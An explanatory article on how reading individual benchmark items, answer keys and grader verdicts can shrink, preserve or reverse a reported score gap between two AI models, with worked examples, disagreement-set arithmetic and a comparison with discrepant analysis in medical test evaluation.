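# How checking individual items changes a benchmark comparison between two models

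## What a benchmark gap is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a way of marking the answers, that people use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and policymakers read differences between scores as differences in ability. The difference between two models' scores on the same questions is the *gap*. Part of a gap may come from one model being better at the tasks, and part from mistakes in the benchmark, such as a reference answer with an arithmetic slip, a question with two defensible readings, or a marking program that rejects a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. The scores alone cannot separate the two, so somebody has to read the individual questions and what each model wrote.

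### From an answer to a score

Each question or task is an *item*. The model receives the item and produces an output, which may be a letter, a formula or a change to a program. A *grader* compares the output with the *answer key*, the reference answer, label or solution that the benchmark's makers supply, and records a mark, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The grader can be a few lines of code that look for matching text, a suite of software tests, a second language model or a person. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, lay the marks out as a grid with one row per model and one column per item. A model's score is the average of its row:

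score of model *i* = (*x*<sub>i1</sub> + *x*<sub>i2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>iN</sub>) / *N*

where *N* is the number of items and *x*<sub>ij</sub> is the mark of model *i* on item *j*.

Grading a model's answer can be complicated. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 items drawn from real issue reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The model receives the issue report and the code from before the fix, and it writes a change. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set passed on the old code and should still pass. The model gets no credit for the item if any test fails. The grader does not compare the model's code with the reference solution, which is a human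 programmer's fix, but it uses tests that were written to check that fix.

Averaging then discards nearly all of this detail. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators routinely discard the item text, test conditions, responses and individual scores after computing the average, which hides faults in individual items. The paper comes with OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses to about 160,000 items.

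"Model A beats model B by two points" means that A's average score was two percentage points higher on these items with this grader. On 500 items, that is ten more marks. Readers usually take it to mean that A is better at this kind of work, which needs more support. Among other things, the marks have to be right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) divides this requirement into task validity (a model should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question) and outcome validity (the grader should report success if and only if the model has solved the task).

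The items also have to represent others like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats this as a statistical problem. According to the news site Executive Gov, it distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar ones. Even after every marking error is corrected, a model can lead by two points on one set of 500 items and have no lead on the next 500.

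### How a mark goes wrong

A wrong mark is either a *wrong fail*, where the grader marks a correct answer wrong, or a *wrong pass*, where it marks an incorrect answer right. Several quite different faults produce wrong marks.

The simplest source of a benchmark gap is a wrong answer key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions. One item asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles between stars. The key gives −√2, but the right answer is 2 − √2, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had given. The writer of the key had the correct expression but made a mistake in the last line. A reader can spot the error without knowing relativity, because 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be negative either.

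Ambiguous questions take more expertise to spot. In one item from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, the task is to compute the ground-state energy of a standard model of interacting spins to three decimals, but the energy formula isn't given. Physicists use two conventions for the spin terms, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A model that picks the other convention gets no credit, even though its physics is correct. Ambiguity can also reward a misreading. Truong and colleagues found an item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, with a prompt in heavy slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and the item tests for harmful stereotyping. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better.

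Sometimes the question and answer key are fine, but the grader rejects a correct answer because of its form. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one item asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader that Truong and colleagues examined accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gives its prices with cents. In PHYBench, another of the physics benchmarks, the grader scores a formula by how many edits separate it from the key, and it gave zero to *P*/(3√6) where the key has the equivalent √6*P*/18. These faults matter more for comparisons than their triviality suggests, because a model tends to format its answers the same way each time. A model that always writes cents can therefore lose marks on many items to one that never does. Where the item prescribes a format, however, Zhu and colleagues count ignoring it as a genuine failure.

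Software tests can be too strict or too lenient. They are too strict when they require something the task doesn't specify. For example, the hidden tests for one SWE-bench Verified item import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue report doesn't contain that name, so a working fix that gives the function any other name fails when the tests try to import it.

Tests are too weak when they let a bad repair pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an item from the web framework Django in which the program must give a database password to another program as text. The human repair converts the password to text first. The original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed, including one from the agent then at the top of the leaderboard. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing repairs from the top 30 agents,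 and about a fifth failed.

A check can be so weak that an agent passes by doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer service agents, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the rules. The agent is supposed to recognise this and decline. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35%, and the empty agent's three-point lead is entirely due to wrong passes.

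Overly literal graders and overly strict tests therefore fail correct answers, and weak tests pass incorrect ones. Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions do both. For example, a model that solves the star problem correctly fails the item, while a model that happens to make the same mistake as the answer key passes.

The mix of causes varies widely between benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues traced 86 of 98 apparent failures of GPT-5.6-Sol to the question or key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. On PHYBench, they traced 13 to the question or key, 40 to the grader and 3 to the model. Someone who checked only the questions and keys would therefore have found the cause of most apparent failures on the first benchmark, but not on PHYBench.

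Those counts include wrong fails but no wrong passes, because the physicists checked only answers that the grader had rejected. Wrong passes are easy to undercount even when people look for them. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

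### Reading the mistakes: ImageNet in 2022

*Manual error analysis* means reading individual items and outputs to decide whether each mark is right. Researchers had long done this on samples. A well-documented early case of reading all of a leading model's mistakes on a major benchmark dates from 2022 and used ImageNet, in which models assign photographs to 1,000 classes. The best models scored around 90% by then, and *When does dough become a bagel?*, by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, examined the remaining errors. It covered all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, an image model with three billion parameters, made on a 20,000-image version of the test in which an image can have several accepted labels.

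A panel of five reviewed the 676 mistakes. For 221 of the predictions, no earlier reviewer had judged that class for that image, so all five panelists rated each one, discussed any disagreements and took the majority view. In 140 cases they found that the prediction was correct or the original label was wrong. The panel then reviewed the rest in detail and overturned more decisions. In total, 298 of the 676, or 44%, no longer counted as clear mistakes because the prediction was right, the case was unclear, or the original label was faulty. (A flow chart in the same paper gives 294.) The title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel that was labeled "dough" and that the model had called a bagel.

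The panel still rated about 40% of the remaining mistakes as major, meaning that someone who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong.

After correcting the labels using ViT-3B's answers, the panel turned to Greedy Soups, a slightly stronger model. On the corrected labels, Greedy Soups had 341 apparent mistakes against 378 for ViT-3B, a lead of 37 images. But 198 of its predictions were new, and nobody had reviewed them. The panel reviewed them and decided that 92 were not mistakes. That left Greedy Soups with 249 mistakes and a lead of 129 images, more than three times as large. Reviewing only ViT-3B's errors would have given only that model credit for correct answers the original labels had missed, and would have badly understated the gap.

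Vasudevan and colleagues also point out that their method could not catch a wrong label if every model they looked at predicted that same label, because the image never came up for review.

Newer systems overtook both models long ago, but label errors still affect measured accuracy. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and a third of the images had more than one valid label. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained image models and by 5 to 6% for language models that accept images. Relabelling alone therefore shifts a comparison between those two kinds of model by several points. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on 10,980 images, about half of them from ImageNet, and found that 42% to 48% of the errors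 of the five most accurate models fell on images with a label flagged as wrong. That is close to the share from 2022, although the 2022 study counted something slightly different, the predictions that a panel accepted.

### What correction can do to a gap

Correcting items usually raises scores. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average when *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam. But even a large rise doesn't change the gap between two models if both gain the same amount.

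After individual items are checked, the gap between two models can shrink, sometimes enough to reverse, stay the same, or grow. Ansari and colleagues' work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions in the theory of solids and liquids, includes examples of all these outcomes. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how any model had answered. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same language model graded the answers before and after these changes.

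| Comparison | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol over Claude Fable 5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 over GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.5 | −3.1 |

All four models gained between 22 and 32 points, and a reader could not have predicted from those gains which gaps between the models would remain. The table also warrants some caution because it covers only 50 questions, so each is worth two points. The models answered the repaired questions afresh, so some of the change in scores comes from chance variation between attempts. Gemini also lacked the tools that the others had.

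Turning a reported gap into a defensible one takes five steps, and the order matters. The checker first puts both models' answers and marks side by side for every item, because two averages don't show which items the models differed on. The checker then chooses which items to read, treating the two models alike; the ImageNet review showed how far a one-sided choice can shift a lead. Third, the checker judges each chosen item by a procedure settled beforehand, ideally without knowing which model gave which answer. The fourth step is to rescore both models, adding and removing marks where needed, and test whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. The last step is to decide what to claim, which may be only that the benchmark cannot distinguish the two models.

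## Which items can change the gap

Once a checker has both models' marks side by side, every item falls into one of four groups: both models right, only A right, only B right, or both wrong. Take an invented benchmark of 500 items on which the grader gave these marks:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 380 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 50 |

Model A has 380 + 40 = 420 marks, or 84%, and model B has 380 + 30 = 410, or 82%. The 380 shared successes add the same amount to both scores and the 50 shared failures add nothing to either, so both groups drop out of the subtraction:

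gap = (A only right − B only right) / *N* = (40 − 30) / 500 = 2 percentage points

The 40 items that only A got right and the 30 that only B got right are the *discordant items*. The same two scores could also come from 10 items that only A got right and none that only B got right, or from 80 and 70. In the first case, A got every item that B got, plus 10 more. In the second, the models have quite different strengths, though their scores still differ by only 10 items.

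*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) compared two older OpenAI models with human annotators. o3-mini disagreed with the annotators on 35 records and GPT-4o on 31. Both models disagreed with them on 20 of the same records, so GPT-4o's lead of four comes from the 15 records where only o3-mini disagreed and the 11 where only GPT-4o did. The researchers then read all 46 records. They attributed a significant portion of the discrepancies to annotator error, and found that in a few cases neither the annotators nor the models had chosen the right class.

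### The same-answer rule

If both models gave the same answer to an item, either both deserve the mark or neither does, so correcting a faulty key changes both marks together and leaves the gap unchanged. For example, if the key is wrong for 25 of the 380 items that both models were marked right on, A and B each lose 25 marks and fall to 79% and 77%, and A still leads by ten items. Only items on which the models gave different answers, called the *disagreement set*, can change the gap.

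Kuboyama (2026) states in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that, for any number of models, an item they all answer the same way cannot change their ranking by accuracy. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) express the accuracy difference between two yes-or-no classifiers using only the items on which the classifiers disagree.

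Checking only the items on which two systems disagree can save a great deal of expert time. In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) ran an old and a new program for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on 4,302 recordings from implanted heart monitors. The programs agreed on 3,995 recordings, and people judged only the other 307. From those judgments, they estimated that the new program correctly dismissed 87.5% of the recordings without the condition. On a separate set of 1,372 recordings, all judged by people, the figure was 88.9%. Disagreements alone give only the difference between two programs' scores, so to estimate the new program's own score they also had to assume how accurate the old program was and how common the condition is.

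Agreement between models shouldn't count as evidence that the shared answer is right. In an exploratory check of GPT and Claude models, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that they picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least for the two smaller of the three Claude models. A benchmark can therefore have many wrong answer keys among the items where both models gave the same answer. These errors distort both scores but don't change the gap between them.

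The disagreement set is larger than the group of discordant items because it also includes shared failures on which the models gave different answers. When each item has a single right answer, the models must have agreed on all 380 shared successes. Suppose they gave the same wrong answer on 30 of the 50 shared failures and different answers on the other 20. On any of those 20, the key may be wrong and one of the models right, so correcting the key would make the item discordant. The disagreement set then contains the 40 + 30 discordant items and these 20, for a total of 90, or 18% of the benchmark.

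### Correcting the 90 items

Suppose a checker now reads all 90 items. Of the 40 marked correct only for A, 12 have wrong answer keys. B had the right answer on 8 of those, and neither model did on the other 4. Of the 30 marked correct only for B, 3 have wrong keys, and A was right on all 3. Of the 20 where both models were marked wrong but gave different answers, A was right on 1 and B on 5.

| Original marks | Finding | Items | Change in A's lead |
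|---|---|---|---|
| Only A right | B was right, A wrong | 8 | −16 |
| Only A right | Both were wrong | 4 | −4 |
| Only B right | A was right, B wrong | 3 | +6 |
| Both wrong | A was right | 1 | +1 |
| Both wrong | B was right | 5 | −5 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **−18** |

A keeps 28 of its 40 items and gains 3 from B's items and 1 from the shared failures, for a total of 32. B keeps 27 of its 30 and gains 8 from A's items and 5 from the shared failures, for a total of 40. The corrected table has 380 items that both got right, 32 that only A got right, 40 that only B got right and 48 that both got wrong. Correcting 21 of the benchmark's 500 items has turned A's lead of ten into a lead of eight for B. If the checker had read only the 70 discordant items and skipped the shared failures, B's lead would have been four.

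A correction can change the gap by one item or two. The gap changes by two when one model loses the mark and the other gains it, and by one when only one model's mark changes. If the models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so any correction changes the gap by two. On an open question, the checker may also decide that both answers are acceptable, which changes the gap by one.

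To overturn a lead of *L* items, the corrections against the leader have to outweigh those in its favour by more than *L*:

2 × (net two-item corrections) + (net one-item corrections) > *L*

In the example, the net counts against A were 8 − 3 = 5 two-item corrections and 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 one-item corrections. Together they moved the gap by 2 × 5 + 8 = 18 items, more than A's lead of 10. If every correction had gone against A, six two-item corrections (1.2% of the benchmark) or eleven one-item corrections would have been enough to reverse the lead. A two-point lead is safe from wrong keys only if the keys are more reliable than can be shown for most benchmarks, or if the mistakes affect both models fairly evenly.

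The table of marks alone isn't enough to prove that a lead will survive, because the checker could judge all 90 items in favor of either model, putting that model ahead by 90. Each unread item can add at most one to either side, so the checker can stop once a model's lead among the judged items exceeds the number still unread. Kuboyama's stopping test applies this reasoning to confidence-based scores as well, and it works in whatever order the checker reads the items.

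### How large the disagreement set is in practice

Models with similar scores often disagree on far more items than the gap suggests. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) used existing model answers to two multiple-choice tests to count how often each pair of models chose different options. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions across 14 disciplines, and their version of GPQA has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs differed on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro items (roughly 1,900 to 4,600 questions) and 17% to 32% of GPQA items (roughly 76 to 143 questions).

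These figures count items on which the models gave different answers, including those both models got wrong, so they measure the disagreement set directly. The models ran with fixed prompts and without random sampling, so rerunning them would not remove the differences.

Yang and Wang used answers that MMLU-Pro's creators and HELM, a public evaluation suite, had already collected from models older than today's leaders. Stronger models can disagree on fewer items, because two models can only differ on an item with one right answer if at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, so two models that both score 95% can differ on at most 10% of the items. Stronger models are also likely to have closer scores, so a few wrong answer keys may still decide which one leads.

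A medical comparison had a similar rate of disagreement. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI o1 pro gave the same answer to 257 of 321 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All of the difference between their scores must come from the other 64 questions (20%). According to the answer key, both models were wrong on 13 of the 257. If a doctor found errors in the key for those 13 questions, correcting them could raise both scores without changing the gap.

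The number of shared failures that belong in the disagreement set, because the two models chose different wrong options, varies a lot. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the answers collected by HELM, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one time in three for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an average of 87% among models that failed the same question. At these rates, about 20, 29 or 6 of the 50 shared failures in the example would belong in the disagreement set.

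### Where the rule needs care

The same-answer rule holds only if the grader gives equal answers equal marks. The GSM8K grader that rejected "$7.00" in place of "$7" doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a language-model judge whose verdict changes when it runs again. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) ran the judge model Mistral Large five times on each test answer because its verdicts varied, whereas a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, was highly consistent. A checker should add any item with matching answers but different marks to the disagreement set, because correcting one of those marks moves the gap by one item.

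Code and essays are a bigger problem. Two models almost never write the same program or essay, so we can't safely assume that marking errors cancel out on items both models passed. Two repairs to a program may both pass weak tests although only one works, or both fail an overly strict test although one works. Suppose the 380 shared successes are code repairs, and better tests would reject 22% of A's and 18% of B's. A would lose about 84 marks and B about 68. The difference of about 15 is larger than A's original lead, and all of it comes from items that would be set aside if we compared only the marks.

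The rule also applies only to changes in how existing answers are marked. If the benchmark's makers rewrite a question and run the models again, as happened with CMT-Benchmark, the new answers can differ even where the old ones matched. Deleting an item that both models got right doesn't change the lead in number of items, but it slightly raises the lead in percentage points because there are fewer items in total.

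Finally, the rule works for accuracy, where each item counts once and separately, but fails for some other scores. One is F1, which is used for systems that search for one kind of case, such as spam. It combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the system finds. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give a ten-item example, adapted here to spam. Program A flags three messages that program B lets through, and only one of them is spam, so B is more accurate by one item. The programs agree on the other seven messages, flagging three and letting four through. Three of these seven are spam. If both programs missed all three, A has the higher F1, at 0.20 against 0, but if both caught them, B has the higher F1, at 0.86 against 0.80. The labels on the agreed items therefore determine which program has the higher F1, although they can't affect the accuracy gap.

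Scores that take confidence into account have the same weakness. Kuboyama studied one that penalises an error more heavily the more confident the model was, so two models that give the same wrong answer with different confidence receive different penalties. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels on the disagreements were always enough to choose between the models by accuracy, but never enough to choose by the confidence-based score.

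### Mistakes that affect both models equally

Reading items shows which marks are wrong. Some algebra shows what to expect from wrong marks before anyone has read anything. Let *f* be the wrong-fail rate, the share of correct answers that the grader fails, and let *g* be the wrong-pass rate, the share of incorrect answers that it passes. If a model's true accuracy is *θ*, its marks come from the correct answers that the grader accepts and the incorrect ones that it lets through:

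measured score = (1 − *f*) × *θ* + *g* × (1 − *θ*) = *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*) × *θ*

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this equation for language-model judges, in slightly different notation. If *f* and *g* are the same for both models, the separate *g* cancels in the subtraction:

measured gap = (1 − *f* − *g*) × true gap

With a wrong-fail rate *f* of 10% and a wrong-pass rate *g* of 5%, models with true scores of 84% and 82% would on average measure 76.4% and 74.7%, so their two-point gap shrinks to 1.7 points. At *f* + *g* = 1 the gap vanishes, because the grader passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. The gap reverses only if *f* + *g* is greater than 1, which means the grader passes incorrect answers more often than correct ones. When *f* + *g* is less than 1, faults that affect both models at the same rate shrink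 the better model's average measured lead but don't reverse it.

That holds in expectation, but the weaker model can still score higher on a particular set of 500 items. Suppose the true lead is ten items and the grader errs independently on each answer, at the same 10% and 5% rates. The expected measured lead is 8.5 items, but the grader's random errors alone give it a standard deviation of about 9, so the weaker model would come out ahead roughly one time in six. A significance test is the usual way to judge whether a lead is larger than this kind of chance variation.

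The same faulty answer key can also affect two models at different rates, because its mistakes may cluster in one kind of question where one model is stronger. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that, in classification, wrong labels are guaranteed to keep the best model ranked first, whatever the models and the data, only if they are spread uniformly over all items and classes. In one experiment with decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, 42% of the labels were wrong and the errors were unevenly spread. The tree that scored best on the faulty labels was 18% less accurate on the true labels than the best tree available.

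### Mistakes that affect one model more

Unequal rates can reverse a comparison without any bad luck. In this example the grader never passes an incorrect answer, but it fails more of A's correct ones than B's:

| | True score | Wrong-fail rate | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90% | 8% | 82.8% |
| **B** | 86% | 2% | 84.3% |

Suppose model A answers 90% of the items correctly and model B 86%, but the grader fails 8% of A's correct answers and 2% of B's. A loses 7.2 points and B loses 1.7. The difference of 5.5 points exceeds A's four-point lead and puts B ahead by 1.5. If B's rate stays at 2%, A falls behind once its own rate exceeds about 6.4%. Wrongly passed answers matter less for models this strong because they give few incorrect answers. If the grader passed 8% of A's incorrect answers, A would gain only 0.8 points.

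Fiedler found a severe case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small and now old models. Gemma led by 4.8 points under the answer key (76.6% to 71.8%) but trailed by 12.7 points when Mistral Large was the judge (69.9% to 82.6%). Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma also trailed under the second judge, by 11.5 points.

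Fiedler gave the judges an unusually hard task. They saw each model's reasoning with the final letter removed and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer. A model could therefore fail despite picking the right letter if its reasoning was thin. The same mechanism applies to judges that see the whole answer, though the size of the error may differ.

Dividing the measured gap by 1 − *f* − *g* undoes the shrinkage if the rates are equal for both models, but it can make such an error worse if they aren't. When Fiedler tried this with rates estimated from Qwen's answers alone, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33. A measured gap can also be right by accident. On the law questions, Mistral Large greatly overestimated both models by nearly the same amount, so the measured gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6.

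Error rates differ between models for several reasons, the most ordinary of which is the format of their replies. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) first graded a pool of models with a program that extracted the first letter it found as the answer. Such a program can record B for a reply that opens with "Both options look plausible", whatever the model goes on to choose. The program misgraded wordy models in particular. After Chen replaced it and graded the same outputs again, scores changed by 5 points on average but by 26 for Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, and changes that uneven could reorder most of a leaderboard.

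Style can also change the gap when the grader or the answer key rewards a surface feature. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes items in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, which rate other models' responses. In some items, the benchmark's makers forced one response to be short and inserted a flaw into a detailed one, and the key marks the short one as better. The key is sometimes wrong, because the loss of detail can do more harm than the flaw. When it is wrong, a reward model that rates detailed responses higher loses marks relative to one that rates short responses higher.

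Differences in caution can similarly change the gap. One model may point out that a question is ambiguous and decline to choose an interpretation, while another guesses what the writer meant. The model that guesses scores whenever its interpretation matches the answer key, while the cautious model gets no marks, even when the question has no single right answer.

The key may also favour one model if its makers used that model, or a close relative, to write or check it. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme version, using one model's answers as the whole key. Other models gained marks when they shared its mistakes and lost marks when they were right and it was wrong. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the key-writing model, especially those from the same company, and made the scores of more accurate models too low. Such a key distorts a comparison most when the newer of two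 models is better than the one that helped to write the key, because the newer model's improvements then count as errors.

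## Choosing the items to inspect

For most benchmarks scored by accuracy, a checker can correct the gap between two models by reading the whole disagreement set and re-marking both models on every item in it. On a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro, that set contains thousands of items, many of which need a specialist, so people look for methods that take less work. Some of these methods only make the corrected gap less certain, but others bias it towards one model.

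In the invented 500-item benchmark, Model A led 420 to 410 on the original marks, but correcting all the errors put Model B ahead by eight.

| What the checker reads | Items | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Every item | 500 | B by 8 |
| The disagreement set | 90 | B by 8 |
| A random sample of the benchmark | 90 | B by 8 on average, with a standard error of about 16 |
| A's failures, crediting only A | 80 | A by 14 |
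| B's failures, crediting only B | 90 | B by 3 |
| Both models' failures, with credits but no debits | 120 | A by 1 |

Reading every item costs more than five times as much as reading the disagreement set and gives the same gap, but it also gives each model's corrected score and the benchmark's fault rate. A random sample of 90 items estimates both without bias, but the models gave the same answer on about 74 of the items, so it provides little information about the gap. The selections in the last three rows cost about as much as the disagreement set and give three different wrong values for the gap.

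Two more options use other models' marks or answers to rank items by how suspicious they look. Their effect on the lead depends on which models are used, so the table has no fixed row for them.

### Reading only one model's failures

The most common mistake is to read only one model's failures, often because its low score surprised somebody. Suppose that on 1,000 items A fails 100 and B fails 120, and that 30% of each model's failures are wrong fails. These errors come from a grader that rejects unusual formats, so there are no wrong passes.

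| Failures reviewed | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 880 | A by 20 |
| B's only | 900 | 916 | B by 16 |
| A's only | 930 | 880 | A by 50 |
| Both | 930 | 916 | A by 14 |

Reviewing only B's failures identifies 36 answers that were actually correct, which puts B ahead. All 36 corrections are right, so a second reviewer who checks each one will find no mistakes. The comparison is still wrong because nobody looked for the 30 corrections that A's score needed.

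B needs 21 corrections to overtake A, so reviewing only B's failures reverses the lead if more than about one in six of them were marked wrong by mistake. The ImageNet panel overturned 44% of one model's apparent mistakes, and the physicists who read GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on Humanity's Last Exam overturned a much larger share. At rates that high, a review of only one model's failures could put either of two close models ahead.

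Reading both models' failures fixes the problem here because the grader made only one kind of mistake. It isn't enough when answer keys are wrong, because a model can also gain marks by matching a wrong key. In the 500-item example, a review of both models' failures finds 4 correct answers from A and 13 from B, which leaves A ahead by 424 to 423. Removing the marks gained by matching a wrong key, 12 for A and 3 for B, puts B ahead by 420 to 412. A checker therefore has to re-mark both models' answers on every item, including answers that originally passed.

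A review of failures also leaves out every item that both models passed, which is a serious gap for code. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) tested the translation of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, another database system. One check passed a translation, recording "ok", if PostgreSQL accepted the code. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking that the things it refers to exist, and about 78% of the "ok" verdicts were uninformative. Among the verdicts that did test those references, a difference in acceptance rates of 6.15 percentage points shrank to 0.45, which chance could easily produce.

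### The same mistake in medical testing

In the 1990s, medical statisticians argued about a very similar procedure called *discrepant analysis*, or discrepant resolution. A laboratory wants to measure the accuracy of a new diagnostic test but can compare it only with an older test that sometimes errs. It runs both tests on every patient, and a third test wherever the two disagree. If the third test agrees with the new one, the laboratory changes the old result to match. Reviewing a model's failures is the same procedure, with the model in place of the new test and the answer key in place of the old one.

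Researchers had been using the procedure to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia when Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that it makes the new test look too accurate, even when the third test is perfect. Researchers re-examine only the disagreements, which can turn into agreements, so the new test's apparent accuracy can only rise or stay the same.

A worked example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written by the US regulator of medical devices, shows the size of the effect. It has 220 patients whose true condition is known:

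| New test | Old test | Patients | New test right | Old test right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 165 | 165 |
| **Total** | | **220** | **212** | **205** |

The two tests agree on 211 patients and disagree on 9. Discrepant analysis assumes that all 211 agreed results are right and retests only the other 9 with a third test, which shows the new test was right on 8. The new test then appears to be right for 219 patients (99.5%), when the true figure is 212 (96.4%). The seven extra patients are those for whom both tests were wrong. According to the FDA guidance, replacing the third test with a coin flip would still raise the apparent agreement. With 9 disagreements, the count would rise from 211 to an average of 215.5.

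The difference between the two tests is still correct, however. Assuming that agreed results are correct gives the old test 211 + 1 = 212 correct results, seven more than the true 205. The new test's count is also seven too high, at 219 instead of 212, so its lead is seven either way. Shared errors inflate both totals equally, so a checker who reads every disagreement and applies each verdict to both models gets the right gap, even though the accuracy calculated for each model is too high.

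The guidance is more cautious, advising that disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. For these 220 patients, the disagreements do show the difference in the number of correct results, but not the ratio of errors. Among the nine disagreements, the old test made eight errors and the new test made one. Over all 220 patients, the old test made 15 and the new test made 8. The difference is seven in both cases, but it may change in a group with a different proportion of sick patients. If models A and B had the same results as the old and new tests, someone who had read only the items they disagreed on could claim that B leads by seven items, but not that B makes an eighth as many mistakes as A.

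Defenders of discrepant analysis were right that leaving the old test's errors alone also distorts the result, usually downwards. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of sick patients but appears to detect 67.1% when judged against a flawed standard. Hadgu, Green and others disputed whether discrepant analysis was the less harmful choice. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that its bias was usually upward and that the size of the bias could be predicted from the characteristics of the tests. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that either the original or the "resolved" figure can be closer to the truth, depending on where the errors fall.

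To fix this, Meier proposed in 1998 that laboratories also run the third test on a random sample of the specimens on which the first two tests agreed, and Hawkins and colleagues worked out the statistics. In their invented example, a laboratory sorts 3,000 specimens into four groups by their results on the old and new tests, then runs a perfect third test on 200 random specimens from each group. Multiplying the share of sick patients in each sample by the size of the group gives an estimate of how many sick patients the group contains. Adding up these estimates puts the new test's detection rate at 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 90% when judged against the old test alone. This takes 800 third tests, and they calculated that checking the new test directly with the same precision would take 1,450.

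In the 500-item example, a benchmark checker can do the same by reading the disagreement set and then drawing a random 50 of the 380 items both models got right. If 2 of the 50 have a wrong answer key, there are probably about 15 such items among the 380. Correcting the keys would lower both models' scores by about 15 items and leave the gap unchanged.

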